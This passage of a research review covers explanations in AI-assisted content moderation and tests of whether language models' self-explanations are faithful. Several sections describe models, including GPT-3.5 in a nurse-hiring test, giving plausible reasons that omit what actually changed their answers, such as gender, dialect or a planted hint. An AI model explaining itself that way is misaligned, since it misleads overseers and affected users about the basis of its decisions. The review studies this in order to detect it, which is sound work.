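The direction of these changes is more informative than their size. A percentage change on a five-point scale depends on whether the lowest score counts as 0 or 1, and with 15 people, one or two can shift the average noticeably. No comparison group read good explanations. The participants rated an imagined system first and then a handful of real ones, which were weak even for 2024. Three of the four models were the small "base" versions of FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca and mT0, and the fourth was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. We can infer little about current models from this result, but it does show that people who know the field can expect far more from explanations than a system delivers.

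The survey also measured participants' opinions without testing whether the explanations helped them judge posts better. Opinions and performance can differ, as in *BIASX*, where workers praised explanations that had not helped them with subtle posts. People could also dismiss explanations that do help.

The human-written reference explanations came from Latent Hatred and HateXplain, and participants judged 38.55% of them not to be good explanations either. Di Bonaventura and colleagues had put the datasets' implied statements and highlighted words into a fixed template. For HateXplain, the result is little more than a statement that the post contains hateful words, followed by a list of them. This is further evidence that the datasets' "human explanations" are a low standard for a model to beat.

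When asked to describe a good explanation, 11 of the 15 participants said it should be coherent with human reasoning, meaning relevant, complete and logically sound. Three wanted it to be coherent with the model's own reasoning. One participant said that an explanation should be "helpful to me and guide my own reasoning". The majority's preference is sensible for someone deciding a case, since a fact about slang is useful whether or not the model relied on it. But an auditor checking the system would need the explanation to match the model's own reasoning.

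### When the assistant is wrong

A moderation assistant will sometimes be wrong, so its effect on accuracy depends on how readers respond to its mistakes. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with people reporting illegal posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such posts, and a report has to include a substantiated reason. A user may have to choose from a long list of criminal provisions, such as the more than 20 on Facebook's form for Germany.

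The 450 participants, all living in Germany, each went through a feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. For each illegal post, they had to pick the provision it violated and explain their choice. A third had no help. Another third had an assistant that highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale. The rest had an assistant that listed arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any.

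Both assistants were right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. For example, one post called foreigners parasites who "should be driven out", which falls under incitement to hatred. An assistant that was wrong might cite the related offence of incitement to crime, the broader offence of defaming a religion, or an irrelevant one such as forging data.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
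|---|---|---|
| Correct provision, assistant right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision, assistant wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time, assistant right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the assistant was wrong, participants who saw arguments for and against chose the correct provision far more often. When it was right, they did slightly worse, but that difference could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most when they were near misses and least when they were irrelevant, presumably because almost anyone can see that a provision on data forgery doesn't apply to a rant about foreigners. The advantage of showing both sides was also smallest for irrelevant suggestions.

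Which design is better overall depends on how often the assistant is right. If p is that share, the expected accuracy is

- one suggestion: 0.867p + 0.460(1 − p)
- arguments for and against: 0.820p + 0.740(1 − p)

Arguments on both sides and a single suggestion give equal accuracy when the assistant is right about 86% of the time (p ≈ 0.86). If the assistant is right 75% of the time, arguments on both sides give 80% accuracy and a single suggestion gives 77%. If it is right 95% of the time, the single suggestion gives 85% accuracy, compared with 82% for arguments on both sides, and is also faster. The 86% figure is rough, because it depends on a 4.7-point difference that may not be real and on errors that the researchers designed. Still, it suggests keeping arguments on both sides for hard cases, where models make more mistakes. Kath and colleagues similarly describe using speed and automation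 for easy cases and careful reasons for hard ones.

Something other than the arguments may have protected people. The assistant that gave one suggestion also highlighted it on the screen, so the highlighting could explain part of the gap. In the other design, the wrong provision still had the strongest arguments and some of the alternatives had only token ones, so participants who chose correctly must often have gone against the balance of what they read. Having to choose for themselves may have mattered more than anything the assistant wrote. Sekwenz and colleagues' main comparisons of accuracy also leave out the participants who worked alone, so they don't show whether either assistant was better than having no assistant.

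Neither assistant improved the reasons that participants wrote. Two trained coders rated the reasons on four qualities, including how many of the required legal elements they covered, and found no significant differences between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, a single suggestion "can degrade" people's reasons compared with working alone. The ratings in the appendix don't support this, since people working alone scored slightly lower on all four qualities, by 0.05 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Everyone was already asked to mark the legal elements and quote the evidence on the form, which may have left the assistants little to add. In any case, a person who picks the right provision with an assistant's help may still be unable to say why it is right.

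Experiments on other kinds of decisions also show why an overall accuracy figure can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only an overall recommendation, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. With the added information, participants correctly accepted or rejected the advice 66.9% of the time, up from 61.8%. They accepted more of the right advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%).

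People did better because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They did not get better at telling good advice from bad. If they had behaved the same way but the advice had been right only half the time, the gain would have shrunk from 5.1 points to 0.6. On subtle hate speech, where GPT-3.5 was right about six posts in ten, accepting its advice more readily would have helped very little.

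### Facts and cues without a verdict

An assistant can also supply information and leave the decision to the reader. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that platforms have few moderators for many languages and outsiders often miss what a post refers to. Two graduate students from Indonesia and Germany judged translated Korean comments and were right on 18 of 32 attempts. Both thought a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" was offensive. Korean annotators did not, because the phrase refers to people who served Japan's colonial rule and whom Koreans widely condemn.

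Park and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the web and write notes that explained the cultural background of each comment but did not judge whether it was offensive. Three non-Korean participants judged 12 comments without the notes and then the same 12 with them. Their accuracy rose from 22% (8 of 36 answers) to 61% (22 of 36).

This is a large gain from a tiny experiment. Participants could answer "I don't know", which counted as a failure and helps to explain why they initially did much worse than chance. Some of the improvement may only reflect a greater willingness to answer. Familiarity may also have helped, since participants got the notes on their second reading of the comments. Even so, the result fits the idea that some readers lack one particular fact. Someone who doesn't know that Identity Evropa is a white-nationalist group is in much the same position as a German student reading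 about Korean collaborators.

A larger trial points the same way. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick out short cues from a text that an existing judgement had overlooked. The value of a cue, in their definition, is

best possible accuracy with the judgement and the cue − best possible accuracy with the judgement alone.

A cue that only repeats what the judgement already reflects has a value of zero, however clearly it is worded. Training rewarded the model for high-value cues, but only if they occurred in the text.

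In a preregistered experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations between users and chatbots were toxic. They always saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of all annotators. Each participant judged seven conversations with each type of help.

| Help, besides the group's verdict | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
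| None | 49.8% (46.0–53.9) |
| Cues from an older method | 48.0% (44.0–51.9) |
| A trained model's prediction | 48.2% (43.8–52.3) |
| ComplLLM's cues | 60.9% (56.7–65.1) |

ComplLLM's cues raised accuracy by 11 points. The prediction had no effect, although in theory it was the most informative type of help. Participants could check a cue against the conversation, but they may have had no reason to trust a bare prediction over their own impression. They could also check the older method's cues, but that method had not been trained to find what the group's verdict missed. Whether readers can verify the information and whether it is new to them both seem to matter.

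An accuracy of 61% is still low for a choice between two answers, and people without help did no better than guessing. The answer counted as correct was the majority opinion of annotators, so the cues taught participants to predict what most annotators would say. Such predictions are useful to a platform that wants consistent decisions, but their accuracy doesn't show that the majority was right about the conversations.

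### Users whose posts were removed

A useful explanation would help someone whose post has been removed to understand the rule, follow it next time and contest the decision if it was wrong, rather than to decide a case. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) summarises an earlier survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, in which 37% did not understand why and only 18% considered the removal appropriate. Users who had received a reason were more likely to think the decision fair. Another earlier study found that explanations helped to guide users' later behaviour, and that it made no significant difference whether a person or a bot had provided them.

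Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, looked for such effects in 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They sorted what users did next into three patterns:

- self-censorship, in which the user posts much less than before
- resistance, in which moderators keep having to act against the user
- compliance, in which the user does neither

Users complied most and withdrew least after a message from a bot. Self-censorship was highest after messages from a shared moderator-team account, and messages from individual moderators fell in between. Differences in resistance were negligible, since most users in every group had no further removals.

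Longer explanations and messages that addressed the user directly were associated with less resistance for routine violations, but could be associated with more for serious ones. Appeals to the good of the community worked better for serious violations. These patterns are tentative. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

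Zhou and colleagues counted any moderator account with "bot" or "auto" in its name as a bot. Many such accounts post fixed messages, so the results for bots should not be read as results for language models. Bots may also handle simpler cases, such as a missing tag in a title, that users can easily fix. Moderators and users weren't assigned to each other at random, so the higher compliance may reflect the type of case rather than the sender. The researchers also identified removals by the messages that moderators left, so they had no comparable group of users who had received no explanation.

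Compliance is also a loose measure of understanding. A user would count as compliant after repeating the same insult in coded language that avoids detection, or after never again having occasion to break the rule. No trial seems to have given users whose posts were removed an explanation written by a current language model and then tested what they had learned. Researchers could randomly assign such users a model-written explanation, a moderator's explanation or only the rule, and later ask them which of several new posts would break that rule. The same trial could include wrongly removed posts, to test whether a fluent explanation discourages justified appeals.

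## Faithfulness, and why reading an explanation cannot establish it

An explanation can help moderators make better decisions even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict, so better decisions don't show that the explanation gives the model's real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers whose highlights look sensible and reject the others, so they make better decisions, although the highlighted words played no part in any answer.

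Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects which features of the input led the model to its verdict and how the model processed them. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a convincing explanation for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes it describes how the model reached that prediction.

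An explanation can also be unconvincing but faithful. Nobody would accept "I flagged this post because it contains the word 'ain't'" as a good reason, but it might be true. An explanation can also faithfully describe the basis for a wrong verdict, so Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to measure faithfulness.

### From a good rating to a basis

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people to judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need one. For moderation, the argument goes as follows:

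- Readers who rate an explanation see the post and the text, but not the process that produced the verdict.
- Two models that reached the verdict on different bases can write the same text.
- The text would get the same rating in both cases, so the rating can't show which basis was at work.

In an invented example, models A and B apply a rule against demeaning migrants to the post "Them newcomers ain't never heard of a bin". Both call the post hateful and write, "The post implies that newcomers are dirty, which demeans them as a group." Model A's decision depends on the implied insult, while model B's depends on the dialect, so B would allow the same insult in standard English. A reader should rate both explanations equally, because they are the same words about the same post.

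In the surveys on clarity and persuasiveness, readers saw only the post and the explanation. Someone who works with model B every day might have noticed that it allows similar insults in standard English, but they would have learned this from the pattern of its verdicts, not from how well any explanation was written.

There is also good reason to think that two models can decide on different grounds and give the same explanation. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. The explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender. A model that ignored gender and weighed only the qualifications could have written any of them.

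Language models learn from human writing, where people often call a post hateful because it demeans a group and rarely because of its grammar. Model B could therefore write a plausible reason no matter what had triggered its verdict.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, much research on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They don't necessarily endorse this assumption, but if it is right, models A and B must disagree about some other posts even if they agree about this one. A rating of the explanation for a single post still can't show the basis for the model's decision, but the model's verdicts on other posts might.

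### Whether a good explanation is some evidence

A good explanation is some evidence that the model could have based its verdict on the reason it gives. No single word in the invented post means "dirty", so a model that mentions dirt has understood the implication, and a model that missed it couldn't have acted on it. But a model that understood the insult may still have reached its verdict for another reason, just as a manager can know the proper grounds for dismissing someone and still act out of a grudge.

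The strength of the evidence depends on how often a model writes a good explanation when it did not use the reason it gives. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of a good text if the model used the reason ÷ chance of a good text if it didn't).

Suppose that, before we read its explanation, a model is as likely as not to have used the reason it gives for a decision. If a weak model writes a good explanation 60% of the time when it used the reason and 20% of the time when it didn't, a good explanation raises the probability that it used the reason to 75%. If the rates for a stronger model are 95% and 90%, the probability rises only to 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show how explanations could become less informative as models get better at writing.

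Research on whether more plausible explanations are also more faithful is mixed. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by activation patching, which swaps internal signals between runs of a model to see which ones matter. Models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, though the sample was small. Larger models may just be better at both, and a correlation across models wouldn't tell a moderator which of one model's explanations to believe. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, found no correlation between an explanation's plausibility and how well it predicted the model's other answers.

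Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, found that a model's explanations mentioned more words that supported the verdict, and fewer that contradicted it, when the verdict was correct than when it was wrong. But a separate, much simpler classifier determined which words counted as support, so the result shows that the explanations mentioned useful evidence, not that the model relied on it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the demand for more plausible explanations may make them less faithful. A good explanation may be weak evidence of what the decision was based on, but nobody has shown how to turn a clarity rating into a probability that the explanation is faithful.

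### When the model is told the verdict

The objection is weakest for explanations written to support a label the model was given. For their survey, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 argue both that each tweet was hateful and that it was not. In defense of a tweet about banning Nazis, GPT-3 wrote that the author was "simply making a suggestion" about what to ban first. Raters found this defense twice as persuasive as the argument that the tweet was hateful.

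Neither text can record how GPT-3 reached a verdict, because nobody had asked it for a verdict. If the researchers had then asked for one and GPT-3 had answered "not hateful", the second text would have matched that verdict, but GPT-3 would still have written it under instructions to argue that side. A reader who saw only the matching text would have no way to know that an equally fluent text for the other side existed.

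An explanation written for a given label can still influence the verdict in some systems. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) includes a set-up in which one model writes an explanation for every possible answer. A second model reads them and chooses the most probable answer, so the explanations help determine the outcome. To tell whether an explanation influenced the verdict, a reader needs to know how the system works, which the explanation doesn't reveal.

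### Removing the reason or adding another

Researchers can learn more by changing the post and asking the model for a new verdict. The simplest counterfactual test is to remove the feature the explanation mentions. If the verdict stays the same, the model evidently didn't need that feature.

"Them newcomers ain't never missed a bin day" keeps the dialect of the invented post but drops the insult. Model A now labels it "not hateful", as its explanation implies, but Model B still labels it "hateful", even though the insult it gave as its reason is gone.

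This test can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful when a post breaks a rule in more than one way. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* that a single toxic element is enough to make a post toxic. If a post contains two insults and the explanation mentions one, removing that one should leave the verdict unchanged even if the model did rely on it.

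Atanasova and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a new input from only the reasons in the explanation. If those reasons were sufficient, the model should give the same answer. One model was asked whether one sentence followed from another. It answered that this was unclear, because people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first. For the invented post, the equivalent input is "Newcomers are dirty", which model B would allow because it is in standard English.

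A different test adds something that the original explanation could not have mentioned:

1. The model gives a verdict on the original text.
2. A second model, the editor, suggests words to insert. Atanasova and colleagues tried four positions in each text, with four suggestions for each.
3. If an insertion changes the verdict, the researchers read the explanation of the new verdict.
4. If the new explanation mentions none of the inserted words, even in paraphrase, it counts as unfaithful.

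In their example, one sentence describes a man in a black suit and the other "a tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence made the model label the two as contradictory, which is reasonable. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention colour.

Model B allows the post "The newcomers have never heard of a bin" but labels it hateful when "innit" is added at the end. If its explanation is that the post calls newcomers dirty, that reason applied equally to the version it allowed.

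An inserted word can also affect the model's prediction indirectly, by drawing its attention to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues think this rarely happens, and that the explanation should mention the word even when it does. They also stress that their test is incomplete, since a poor editor may fail to find the insertion that would expose an unfaithful explanation.

Such edits are harder to make for hateful posts than for sentences about suits. Mothilal and colleagues point out that toxicity is ambiguous and that it is difficult to write meaningful altered versions of a toxic post. Rewriting a post in standard English might also remove its irony or change who seems to be speaking. A researcher should therefore include control versions that change the wording but keep both the insult and the dialect. If the verdict changes just as often for these versions, the model is merely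 sensitive to rewording.

Matton and colleagues extended this approach to produce a score. Another model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and rewrites the question, changing one concept at a time. The researchers measure how much each change shifts the model's answers and how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so it is high when the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted this kind of graded measure instead of a yes-or-no test, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails.

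### Planting a bias

With an ordinary post, researchers have to guess what else might have influenced the verdict. Turpin and colleagues (2023) avoided this by planting hints, such as a suggested answer or sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". They then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hints.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a simple test of faithfulness. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours one of the other options. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, and count its reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

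For model B, the hint could be "A senior moderator thinks this post is hateful", added to the standard-English version, which the model allows without the hint. If the verdict changes to "hateful" and the explanation mentions only that the post calls newcomers dirty, then model B's explanations can omit something that changed its verdict, but the test doesn't show what role dialect plays. To plant a dialect bias, the researchers could put sample decisions in the prompt in which every post in dialect is labelled hateful.

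Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise the planted pattern, in which case it can hardly be expected to report it. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but an explanation that omits an unrecognised influence still misleads the user about what made the difference to the decision.

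Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. A few sentences can't include everything that happened in a large network. They therefore generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where n is the number of explanations generated after the model switched to the hinted answer, c is how many mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. If 2 of 20 mention it, the chance is 10% for a single explanation and 45% for five.

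The chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint rises with k as long as the model sometimes mentions it, so the rise alone is a weak defence. Comparing different hints is more useful. Zaman and Srivastava found a large rise for the professor's opinion but little for hints hidden in formatting, which suggests that models omit different influences for different reasons. A user whose post is removed gets only one explanation, so it doesn't help them that another attempt might have mentioned the real influence.

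Their distinction does matter for model B, whose explanation has two faults. It omits the dialect, which might only make it incomplete. It also gives a reason that makes no difference to the verdict, and adding more reasons wouldn't correct that.

### Asking the model for an edit

Researchers can also have the model propose the change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, describe three stages. The model classifies a text, then edits it as little as possible so that its own verdict would change, and finally classifies the edited text. They measure success by the flip rate:

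flip rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)].

Here xᵢ is an original text, x′ᵢ is its edited version, and f is the model's verdict on a text. The bracket is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they don't, and N is the number of texts. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the verdict.

If model B acts in line with its explanation, it will edit the insult and produce something like "Them newcomers ain't never missed a bin day". It will then label its corrected version hateful. The final stage has to take place in a new conversation, because if the earlier verdict and edit are still in context, the model may just give an answer consistent with them.

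A high flip rate means little if the edits are too large. Replacing the whole post with "Lovely weather today" would almost certainly change the verdict, but it wouldn't show what was wrong with the original. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simple descriptions of people and houses. The set of possible descriptions was small enough to get the model's verdict on every one and find the smallest edit that changed it. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to edit a house's description so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, it often chose the largest house available, with the most rooms and floors. When told to make the smallest possible change, models usually changed too little to alter the verdict.

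A moderation study can't find the smallest successful edit by listing every possible version of a post, because there are too many. It can still report how much of each post the model kept. Kalyvas and colleagues do this by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original post into the edited one.

### Asking people to predict verdicts

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do with similar posts. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

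The measure is precision, the share of readers' predictions that match the model's answers to related questions, counting only questions where the explanation allows a prediction. Readers must rely on the explanation wherever it applies and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps.

To check that this test works, Chen and colleagues made a model defend answers it had rejected. Precision was 83.4% for explanations of the model's own answers and 38.2% for explanations of the rejected ones. The test can therefore detect some explanations written for a supplied label, even when they would look fine on their own. The rejected answers were also wrong, which may have made the difference larger.

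A reader might have predicted the answers without an explanation, so high precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) therefore tested people's predictions with and without explanations. Participants saw a question and a "robot's" answer, then predicted what the robot would say to a related question, whether or not they agreed with the robot. The explanations improved their predictions.

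Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used other language models to make the predictions and divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped almost as much, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from reasons any capable model would have given for that answer. But the model's own explanations were consistently a few percentage points better, which is the best support for the view that self-explanations contain some information about the basis for the model's answer.

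### A batch of 100 posts

A result from one post could be a fluke, so an auditor would test many. Suppose models A and B each call the same 100 dialect posts hateful and write identical explanations, each mentioning an implied insult to newcomers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean clarity rating, 1–7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Explanations that mention dialect | 0 | 0 |
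| Verdicts changed by rewording, with insult and dialect kept | 4 | 4 |
| Verdicts changed by removing the insult | 85 | 12 |
| Verdicts changed by removing the dialect | 5 | 71 |
| Verdicts changed by the model's own edit | 83 | 14 |

The clarity ratings are the same, but model A's flip rate on the altered posts is 0.83 and model B's is 0.14. Insults do have some effect on model B's verdicts, since removing them changed 12 verdicts and rewording alone changed 4. Model B's explanation may be fairly faithful for a few of the posts.

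Suppose readers predict the verdicts on the 200 posts from which either the insult or the dialect has been removed. Without an explanation, they expect every verdict to stay the same, and are right about 110 of model A's verdicts (15 + 95) and 117 of model B's (88 + 29). With the explanation, they expect the verdict to change only when the insult is removed, and are right about 180 of model A's (85 + 95) but only 41 of model B's (12 + 29). The normalised gain is 0.78 for model A and −0.92 for model B, so model B's explanations, though clear and sensible, make readers' predictions worse.

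For the planted hint, the auditor could take the 71 posts that model B allows in standard English and add the senior moderator's opinion. Suppose 30 verdicts switch to "hateful" and only 3 of the new explanations for those verdicts mention the opinion. The other 27 are failures, so the failure rate is 27 out of 30, or 90%. The 41 posts whose verdicts didn't change are excluded because the hint had no effect to report.

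A third model might change its verdict on 80 posts when the insult is removed and on 60 when the dialect is removed. It would call many of the posts hateful only when both features were present. Its explanation would then be true but seriously incomplete, and a simple pass or fail would not show that.

### Consistent answers and inner processes

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests all measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. A faithful explanation has to be consistent with the model's behaviour, but consistency is not enough, because a model could produce its verdicts and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree.

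They also argue that a pass is always provisional, since the next edit might reveal an inconsistency. They compare the tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, and say that a real test of faithfulness would be more like a lie detector, which picks up signs the suspect can't easily control. The results also depend on which test is used. On one set of logic problems, the share of a single model's explanations that passed ranged from 2% to 68% across the tests.

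Their own measure, CC-SHAP, examines the model's workings a little more closely. It hides different combinations of input words to estimate how much each word contributes to the verdict, then does the same for the explanation. The score is high if the same words matter for both. For model B, "ain't" would contribute a lot to the verdict and "bin" to the explanation, so the score should be low. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this too a measure of consistency, because similar contributions don't prove that the same process produced both outputs.

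The criticism is sound, but it weakens the evidence from a passed test much more than the evidence from a failed one. If model B keeps its verdict when the insult is removed and drops it when only the dialect is removed, its stated reason is not what decides these cases. An auditor can establish this without looking inside the model. Many of an auditor's questions are about behaviour anyway, such as whether the system would treat the same insult alike in two dialects.

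If the explanations pass, the auditor can claim only that they matched the model's behaviour on posts like those tested. That is useful if the sample resembles the platform's ordinary traffic, but it gives little protection against a rare trigger that nobody thought to test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that an average score like theirs may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

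An appeal concerns one post, so the average matters less than the model's treatment of that post. The appeal body could rewrite the disputed post in standard English, keep the insult, and submit it several times, because a model's answers can vary. If the model consistently allows the rewritten post, the insult alone was not enough to produce the original verdict, regardless of the explanation sent to the user.

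## What tests of faithfulness have found

Researchers have run few faithfulness tests on explanations of moderation verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from tests on film reviews, medical records, logic problems and quiz questions. A model's explanations of its own answers often help an observer predict what it will do, but they also often leave out something that changed its answer.

### Whether models stand by their reasons

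In 2025, Mothilal and colleagues examined free-text explanations of toxicity verdicts. They left the posts unchanged and questioned the models about their own reasons, in three stages:

1. The model decides whether a post is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. The researchers show it the post and its list, and ask whether the verdict needs further reasons, either from the post or from outside knowledge.
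3. They ask about the reasons individually. If the verdict was "toxic", they show the model one reason at a time and ask whether it is enough. If the verdict was "not toxic", they leave out one reason at a time and ask whether the remaining ones need additions.

In the third stage, each reason for "toxic" should be sufficient alone, and each reason for "not toxic" should be necessary. This is because one threat makes a post toxic whatever else it contains, while a post is harmless only if it has no threats, slurs or other violations.

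The researchers tested three Llama models and one Ministral model on five datasets, including HateXplain. The table averages their results over the five datasets. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Strength of the reasons | Each reason sufficient ("toxic") | Each reason necessary ("not toxic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
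| Llama, 70 billion | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

All four models gave reasons that scored fairly well at the first stage, but no reader rated those reasons. The strength score mostly measures the model's confidence in the words it generated, and gives a small weight to how closely they relate to the post.

At the second stage, the largest Llama model rated its list of reasons sufficient for more than 90% of posts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did so for about 40% to 60% of posts, but then added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral rated its list sufficient only three times in the whole experiment. Ministral and the smallest Llama often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

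The third stage went badly for every model. The sufficiency score is

weight × confidence in the answer × (1 − new information in any added reasons),

where the weight is 1 if the model answers that the reason is enough, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it answers no. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had an average confidence of 0.606, but its added reasons scored 0.425 for new information, and 0.606 × 0.575 is about 0.35. The 70-billion-parameter model understood the question better but tended to answer that one reason was not enough, which limits the score to 0.1. Ministral's 0.30 for necessity is no achievement either, because it asked for more reasons whatever the verdict had been.

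The largest model's answer may sometimes have been right. Suppose a model labels the Identity Evropa tweet hateful for two reasons, that it names a white-nationalist group and that it presents the group as a way forward. Neither reason is enough on its own, since a news report could name the group, but together they might be. A low score can therefore mean that the model split one argument into parts.

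Mothilal and colleagues rightly keep argument-based consistency separate from faithfulness, because a model could defend an invented reason through all three stages without ever having used it. Their result matters more for a user who challenges a removal, because these models would often answer no or give a new reason if asked whether their stated reason was enough. All four models were small or middling even by 2025 standards, so a current model may do much better.

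### Highlighted words

Highlights are easier to test than sentences because a researcher can delete the highlighted words and see what happens to the verdict. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested hate-speech classifiers this way on HateXplain and a set of Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. The classifiers were built on BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model than the ones that write explanations. The highlights were the words that got the most weight in the classifier's attention, an internal step that combines information from different words. The researchers acknowledge that attention may not reflect how the classifier decides.

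They measured plausibility by how far the highlights overlapped with those of human annotators. For faithfulness they used two measures:

- comprehensiveness, the loss of confidence in the verdict when the highlighted words are removed (high is good)
- sufficiency, the loss of confidence when only the highlighted words are kept (low is good)

In Portuguese, one classifier scored best on word overlap with people's highlights and on both measures of faithfulness. In English, the classifier with the highest overlap, 0.68, ranked first of ten on sufficiency but sixth on comprehensiveness. The classifier with the highest comprehensiveness ranked seventh on overlap, at 0.50. Across all ten English classifiers, the correlation between overlap and comprehensiveness is about 0.4, so highlights that looked more human were, if anything, slightly more faithful.

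The difference between plausibility and faithfulness was clearer on a second set of measures, which account for the weight given to each word. One training method aligned the classifier's attention with human highlights while it learned to classify. The other had it predict hidden parts of those highlights before it learned to classify. In both languages, aligning attention produced more plausible highlights but predicting hidden parts produced more faithful ones, so a platform that chose the method whose highlights looked more sensible would have picked the less faithful one.

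Muscato and colleagues also find that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are negatively correlated, which they call a "trade-off". But high scores are better for comprehensiveness and low scores are better for sufficiency, so the negative correlation means that explanations that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other.

### Explanations in a different language from the post

A platform whose auditors read English may need an English explanation of a verdict on a Hindi post. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested how this difference in language affects faithfulness in three tasks, which were hate speech, fact verification and logical inference. For hate speech, they translated HateXplain posts into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters give a verdict, copy out the words of the post that supported it,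 and write a short explanation. They varied only the language of the explanation and kept the copied words in the language of the post.

The researchers then masked the copied words and asked the model for a new verdict. The table gives the share of hate-speech verdicts that changed. A higher share means the verdicts depended more on the words the model had cited.

| Language of the post | Qwen, explanation in same language | Qwen, explanation in English | Llama, explanation in same language | Llama, explanation in English |
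|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 71.4% | 52.0% | 88.4% | 67.6% |
| Hindi | 61.6% | 56.7% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| Arabic | 64.3% | 53.3% | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| Bengali | 66.8% | 61.3% | 81.0% | 78.8% |

The share fell in all eight comparisons, by an average of about 10 points for Qwen and 6.5 for Llama, while the accuracy of the verdicts hardly changed. Most of Llama's drop came from Chinese, and its share fell by only about 2 points in the other three languages. The paper's most prominent figure, a drop of up to 5.7 times, comes from fact verification in Hindi and doesn't apply to hate speech.

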